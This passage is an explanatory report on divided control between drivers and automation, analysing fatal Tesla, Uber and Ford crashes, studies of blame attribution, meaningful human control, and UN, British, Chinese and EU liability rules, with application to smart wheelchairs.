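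The survey gives little support to the argument that switching the system off when the driver steers avoids confusion about whether the driver or the car is steering. Most owners in every group thought their system stayed on when they steered, including those whose system switched off. A Tesla driver who believed this could move over to give a truck more room, then relax their grip and expect the car to stay in its lane, even though lane centring had stopped.

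## What do crashes show about authority divided between driver and automation?

When a driver overrides one function of a partially automated car, the others may keep running. A Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, did this on 25 April 2019, shortly before the car killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle.

### The accelerator at Key Largo

The Tesla, a Model S, was on Autopilot, which used adaptive cruise control to manage speed and braking and Autosteer to keep the car in its lane. The driver dropped his phone and reached down to look for it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the car's data showed that he had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and took the car to 17 miles an hour above the speed limit. The Miami Herald reported that the car ran the stop sign at the end of the road at 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the couple standing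 next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The cruise control could not slow the car while the driver held the accelerator down, so he alone controlled the speed while he was looking at the floor. But pressing the accelerator does not switch off Tesla's Autosteer, which is designed to stay on until the driver brakes, turns the wheel or cancels it.

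Releasing the pedal might not have prevented the crash, because Autopilot could not yet respond to stop signs in 2019. The cruise control might still have braked for the parked Tahoe, and at the 45-mile-an-hour limit the car would have needed about half as much distance to stop.

Tesla blamed the driver alone, saying he was speeding, distracted and "overriding Autopilot" with his foot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Claims Journal gives a narrower account, in which he overrode only the cruise control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had falsely claimed Autopilot could stop without the driver's help.

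They also objected to where Tesla let people use Autopilot. At Key Largo, the driver could use it on a road that ended at a junction. After a fatal Autopilot crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, had asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contrasts carmakers that enforce such limits in software with those that rely on drivers to observe them.

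### The Benavides verdict

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The driver had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports $129 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had to pay its third of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, and all the punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

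The result depended partly on who sued. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so the driver's share of the fault did not bar their claim.

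The two sides also disagreed about a pretrial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensation. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla applied the multiple to its own $43 million share. That would limit punitive damages to $129 million and bring the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs applied it to the full compensation, which was also $129 million, giving a cap of $387 million and leaving the award unchanged.

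On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal court hearing Tesla's appeal to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's three-to-one limit.

### The test car in Tempe

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was meant to drive itself on a mapped route. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system and employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

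NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and its cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
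| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for a second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits her at 39 miles an hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in it. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian.

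Two further design choices kept the car from braking hard. The first was the one-second delay, which Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, either the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The second was a rule that the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

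Braking could still have made the impact much less severe. If the car had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 miles an hour instead of 39. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, and Uber also limited how quickly the system could increase braking.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The factory braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation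 assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably shows the best the factory system could have done.

### The operator and the prosecution

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet, but she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

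The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or slow the car. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months before the crash.

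NTSB investigations do not assign legal fault, and US law bars using the agency's reports as evidence in damages suits. One Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminally charging Uber, and another charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and let its own system brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. These changes suggest that the incompatibility with Volvo's system was an engineering problem the company could solve.

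### Two hands-free Fords

In 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, a partial automation system that Ford sells to customers, hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered. The version of BlueCruise in these cars combined cruise control with lane centring and allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 miles an hour on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column checked where the driver was looking.

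On 24 February in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford driver heading to a charging station was travelling at about 75 miles an hour in a 70 zone. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane, and its driver, who died in the crash, had been drinking heavily. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at the navigation screen and glanced at the road three times, for about one second in total.

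On 3 March in Philadelphia, a woman was driving a Ford at 72 miles an hour through a work zone with a limit of 45. One man's car had broken down in the left lane, and another man had stopped behind it to help. Both men died in the crash. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. A car ahead of hers swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash and may have hidden them from her until then.

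The Fords' cruise control was designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 miles an hour. Ford chose this limit to avoid false braking, because sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the limit.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on in both cars but would act only at the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, it detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level. Ford told investigators that it did not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in these conditions. At highway speed, drivers with their hands off the wheel were therefore the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car.

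### What the driver camera missed

Ford's camera system was supposed to keep drivers ready for that task. It warned them after they looked away from the road for 5 seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance back restarted the count, so a driver could look away almost all the time without getting a warning.

The San Antonio driver received two warnings in the 30 seconds before the crash, the second one 8 seconds before impact. He had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds. During the last 5 seconds, the system still classified him as attentive. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, now requires a warning after a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. His glances away from the road would have exceeded that limit.

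The Philadelphia driver appeared to be holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone, the system wrongly recorded him as looking through the windscreen every time.

BlueCruise also stayed on when drivers steered a little within the lane, but neither driver was doing so. The NTSB notes that such shared steering helps keep drivers engaged, but only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

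### Speed and the safety board's recommendations

The Mach-E had an optional cruise control mode that adjusted the car's speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise did not require it, and the Philadelphia driver was apparently not using it. Even with it on, she could have set a speed up to 20 miles an hour above the work zone's limit of 45. At 45, she would have had a clear view for nearly 8 seconds instead of 5, barring other traffic, and she would have been out of the speed range in which the cruise control was designed to ignore stopped cars.

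The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. In its findings on the Philadelphia crash, it criticized Ford for letting BlueCruise run at such a speed.

The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, tighten the speed tolerance, and detect repeated short glances and phones held in front of the driver. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and data recording in all new cars with partial automation. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how carmakers should combine these systems. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford said it would seriously consider the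 recommendations. The NTSB cannot compel Ford or the regulators to act.

Automatic emergency braking that meets the federal standard could reduce injuries even at speeds where the standard does not require a car to avoid the crash. The NTSB calculated that a car braking hard from 62 miles an hour must start about 45 metres before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car that started braking at the same point from 74 miles an hour would hit the vehicle at about 39. The NTSB cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76 per cent for an impact at 74 miles an hour and below 1 per cent at 39.

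### The Autopilot recall and later inquiries

NHTSA, which can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added warnings and checks on the driver.

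NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash and owners could reverse part of the remedy.

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla system that also drives on city streets but still requires the driver to watch the road. The first opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second opened in October 2025 after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes, and it covered about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise. Opening an investigation does not establish that a car is defective.

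### What the cases have in common

At Key Largo, Williston and Tempe, and in both Ford crashes, the person responsible for catching the automation's mistakes was not paying enough attention to do so. At Williston, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Drivers also get distracted without automation, so these cases alone cannot show how much of the inattention automation caused. But in Tempe and San Antonio, the car kept driving smoothly through long periods of inattention that would probably have sent a manually driven car off course.

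In each case, braking that might have helped was also overridden, switched off or limited by design. There were reasonable grounds for each choice, since drivers should be able to override cruise control and a car that brakes needlessly for a bridge may cause a crash. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the opposite danger, because the plane's automation acted on a false reading and repeatedly overrode attentive pilots.

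Designers justified weak or delayed braking partly by expecting the driver to act. That justification weakens if the car has evidence that its driver is not watching, because the driver is then less likely to avoid an obstacle. The car could then brake on less certain evidence, or slow down before there is any obstacle. The San Antonio car had warned its driver twice in half a minute and was still travelling at 75 miles an hour. The Tempe car had a camera pointed at its operator, but Uber used the recordings only for occasional checks afterwards.

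The people in these cars also had little information about which protections were working. Uber's operator got no signal when the system began holding back its brakes, and Ford's manual did not mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit. Better explanations might not have changed what these drivers did, since the NTSB found no sign that the San Antonio driver misunderstood BlueCruise. The NTSB considers design that keeps drivers involved more effective than instructions.

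Crash files cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall, because they contain only the crashes that happened. Suppose a group of cars would have had 100 crashes without a system, and the system prevents 30 and causes 10 new ones. Investigators will find 80 crashes, including the 10 it caused, and no record of the 30 it prevented. Measuring risk from NHTSA's 956 Autopilot crashes would require knowing how far people drove with the system on, in what conditions, and how often similar drivers crashed without it.

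The files also miss some crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, a month later, when the NTSB called. Carmakers may therefore never learn of many minor crashes. One of the San Antonio car's recorders also saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power.

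## Who is responsible for what a shared command does?

When a computer blends two commands, the resulting motion may match neither. In the pillar example, averaging two safe commands caused a crash.

The chair's path does not show who was at fault, because different inputs can produce the same path. The table gives three ways the chair can drive straight into the pillar. In the table, α is the weight given to the computer's input.

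| User's command | Computer's command | α | Final command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 20° right | 0.5 | Straight ahead |
| Straight ahead | 20° right | 0 | Straight ahead |
| 20° left | Straight ahead | 1 | Straight ahead |

In the first case, the fault is in the averaging rule, so responsibility seems to lie with whoever chose that rule. Dividing the blame according to the weights would make no sense, because the user and the computer each had half the influence and neither made a mistake. In the second case, the user hit the pillar without any help from the computer. In the third, the computer overruled a user who would have missed the pillar.

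### What a recorder would have to store

To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs both inputs, the weight and the final command, all timed by the same clock. The weight may seem unnecessary, since the investigator can calculate it from the other three:

α = (final command − human command) / (machine command − human command)

But this doesn't work when the two commands are equal. A stored weight can also be used to check the software. If the stored weight is 0.2 and the calculated weight is 0.5, the program did not blend the commands as its designer intended.

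The recorder should also store how the chair actually moved, because a wheel can slip or jam. Sensor readings and warnings would help show what the computer had detected and what the user could have known. With a haptic steering wheel, the recorder should store the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately, because the same wheel angle could come from a relaxed driver following the motor or a tense driver resisting it.

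According to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Chinese standards distinguish between an event data recorder, which records the crash, and a second system, which records what the automated driving system was doing. The mandatory standard for the second system took effect in January 2026.

Even a complete record would not show why someone steered left. It could also reveal everywhere a wheelchair user goes. A designer could limit this privacy risk by overwriting the data every 30 seconds and saving it only after a collision.

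### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people in the United States to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, one a person and the other a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both had made a mistake.

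Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver much more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, the 786 participants in the first study rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine.

The machine's rating depended on whether it was paired with a person or another machine, even though the actions in the stories were identical. It averaged 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when a machine drove and a person monitored it, and 53 when a person drove and a machine monitored them.

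The difference between person and machine was smaller in later studies, at about 11 points among 375 people who read mock newspaper articles and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers when both parties err, so lawmakers should set the safety standards. The 2.6-point difference is weak support for their prediction about juries, and the Benavides verdict was not lenient towards Tesla.

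Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found the opposite bias when only one party caused the crash. Their participants judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than an equivalent one caused by the driver. People therefore do not always favour the machine, though this does not contradict the result for two mistakes. Neither paper tested a blended command. In the stories by Awad and colleagues, readers knew what each driver had done.

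### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over an automated system. Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even while software controls almost everything the aircraft does.

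In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. The NTSB's findings suggest that she had enough control to be partly at fault, so the idea applies less to the charge against her than to what the prosecution left out, namely Uber's poor supervision and the design of its braking system.

The Key Largo case fits less well, because the jury assigned part of the fault to Tesla even though the driver was plainly careless. The Lion Air pilots had far less chance of preventing their crash, but Boeing was also blamed. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX.

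These cases suggest that who is blamed depends partly on whether the case is a criminal prosecution or a claim for compensation. A prosecutor can often identify a careless act by the driver more easily than a crime by a company. Someone seeking compensation has a reason to look for a defect, because the manufacturer can usually pay more than the driver. A few famous cases cannot show, however, how often blame falls on the wrong person.

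### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked what kind of control would keep people responsible for what a machine does. The phrase came from debates about autonomous weapons. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human reasons for acting.
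- **Tracing:** its actions can be traced to at least one person, such as a designer or user, who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

A stopped car on a motorway is a good reason to brake. The Ford in San Antonio did not meet the tracking condition because its cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at that speed and its driver was not watching the road. With an attentive driver, the same car could have met the condition.

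Tracing is harder to judge. Ford's engineers knew that detection was limited by speed, but they were not in the car. The driver seems to have understood that he had to supervise, but the manual did not mention the limit. If tracing requires only a general understanding, he may have met the condition. If it requires knowing when the car will fail to brake, he probably did not, and responsibility traces more clearly to Ford.

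This kind of control differs from control authority. Both Ford drivers could have braked at any moment, so they had plenty of authority, but the car and driver together did not respond to the danger. Automatic emergency braking can act before the driver does and still meet both conditions, provided it responds to the right dangers and its designers understand its limits.

The main criticism is that the conditions are too vague to apply. The driver may want to hurry, while a passenger wants a smooth ride and the law requires a lower speed. An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "relevant reasons" which of these should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) replied by arranging reasons on a scale, from a driver's immediate intention to turn or brake, through longer-term plans, to the general aims of society. A designer can then state which reasons the car should respond to and whose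 they are.

The scale makes the disagreement easier to locate but does not resolve it, because someone still has to rank the reasons. The two conditions are more useful for finding faults in a design than for dividing damages in court. A carmaker could also meet the tracing condition on paper by training drivers thoroughly in a system's weaknesses, then blame them for failing at a task that few people can do for hours.

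### UN rules for partial automation

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions that carmakers must meet to have partial automation systems approved in countries that apply the regulation. It calls these driver control assistance systems, and its introduction states that "there is no transfer in the driver’s responsibility for control of the vehicle".

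The driver is therefore responsible before, during and after a handover. The carmaker must make the handover manageable. If the system reaches its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and end its help in a way the driver can control, allowing for reaction time. If a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking as the system reaches certain limits, the car must avoid a sudden loss of steering support. If the driver does not respond to repeated warnings, the car must stop safely.

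Some requirements address problems in the crashes described earlier. An active system must not switch off the car's automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system did in Tempe. The carmaker must document any limit the system cannot detect and justify why the system is still safe. The car must monitor the driver, although UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

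The regulation governs vehicle design and does not set rules for drivers. National law determines who pays or goes to prison after a crash. A carmaker that had broken the approval rules would find it harder to defend itself in court, but the regulation does not assign it any share of the fault.

The original version did not allow the system to start manoeuvres by itself. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road safety group, explains that new amendments allow this, for example when overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver's hands can be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the amendments were adopted in June. According to the European Commission (2025), such changes take effect unless enough countries object within six months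 of notification. That period would end around the turn of the year.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative warned that the amendments could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The concern is reasonable, because the driver would still be responsible for overtaking even if the car began the manoeuvre on its own while the driver's hands were off the wheel.

### Britain's transition demand

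Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives, but they remain responsible for other things, such as being fit to drive.

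When the car needs the person to take over, it issues a transition demand, which PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) defines as a timed demand to assume control. If the car allows 10 seconds and runs a red light after 6, a person who has not yet taken over is immune. After 12 seconds, they have generally lost that immunity, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation.

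The Act also covers the moments just after a handover. Suppose the person takes the wheel after 4 seconds, when the car is already heading for a cyclist, and hits the cyclist a second later. They are still immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier and not also from their own careless driving. The standard is a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which should let a court consider that the person had only just taken over.

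The accused person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. They would probably need the car's data to do so.

The Act works best if control passes at a clear moment. A user-in-charge is someone who could control the car "but is not controlling it", so a person who shares the steering does not fit the definition. Drivers of partially automated cars often brake or steer before the system switches off, and they may do the same in self-driving ones. Each authorisation can specify when a feature counts as engaged, and whether a driver has committed an offence could depend on that definition.

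Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Under a separate 2018 Act, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The immunity does not cover partial automation, so someone using hands-free assistance in Britain remains responsible throughout, including during and after a handover.

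### China's rules

China also holds drivers responsible while partial automation is on. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes a man named Wang who drank alcohol, switched on his car's assisted driving and fitted an illegal device to defeat its monitoring. He then fell asleep in the passenger seat. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road. A court convicted him of dangerous driving, and the Supreme People's Court published the case in February as a guide for other courts.

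Wang is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he deliberately disabled the safeguard. Responsibility is harder to assign when a driver reacts slowly to a car that has steered the wrong way. In September, the same court issued guidance on compensation for such crashes. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reports that victims can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a defect and the driver's fault together cause the harm.

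Article 1172 of China's Civil Code, which the guidance cites, divides liability according to each party's share. If nobody can determine the shares, the parties pay equally. Without a record of the two inputs, a driver who contributed little to a crash could owe half the compensation. The guidance allows courts to order manufacturers and others who hold the data to hand over true and complete records.

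From 1 January 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard will set safety and data-recording requirements for partial automation systems. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have such systems. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) describes the April draft, which kept the driver responsible and required systems to temporarily lock out drivers who repeatedly took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road.

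Under these rules, the driver is responsible both before and after a handover from partial automation. A draft Chinese traffic law would change this for self-driving cars. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026), the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active. A company that says its system was not involved would have to prove it, whereas the British Act puts the burden of proof on the driver who claims immunity.

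The Chinese draft bases responsibility for violations on whether the function was active. This covers a handover until the system switches off, but the car's earlier driving could still cause a violation a second later. Crash compensation would still depend on fault and defects. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes separate draft rules that would require a Level 3 car to stop safely if its driver ignored a request to take over.

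### Wheelchairs as medical devices

Smart wheelchairs come under medical-device law, which mainly determines whether a manufacturer may sell a product. In the United States, powered wheelchairs are Class II devices, the middle of three risk classes, and manufacturers generally have to show substantial equivalence, as Intuitive did for its force feedback instruments. In the European Union, they are in the lowest class, so a manufacturer can usually declare that its chair meets the rules without outside approval. Software that drives a device or influences its use is in the same class as the device, so adding steering help does not by itself move a chair to a higher class.

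The international wheelchair standards, the ISO 7176 series, include tests of stability, braking and control systems, but no legal handover like Britain's transition demand. ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, covers some machines that carry people, but its 2014 edition excludes medical devices. A 2017 technical report, IEC 60601-4-1, is more relevant. It gives manufacturers guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy, including how to describe the division of tasks between the operator and the machine, but it does not set rules for assigning fault.

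Neither the device rules nor these standards name one responsible party during or just after a handover. Suppose a chair steers its user down a corridor, stops helping at a doorway and clips a bystander a second later. The manufacturer should have considered that hazard in its risk analysis and may be liable if the design was defective. The user may be liable for careless driving, but only if a reasonable person in that position could have avoided the bystander. The same questions apply if the chair was still blending the user's command with its own when it hit the bystander.

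Several other parties may be involved. One company may have made the chair and another the add-on that corrects it, and a clinician may have chosen the settings. If the manufacturer relied on a proof of safety that assumed a particular model of the user, someone has to show that the model fitted this user. A person with dementia may be unable to judge the risk, and blame could then fall on the nearest carer.

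A new European Union product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. This gives an injured person a better chance of obtaining the chair's records, but it does not help if the chair never stored the joystick command.
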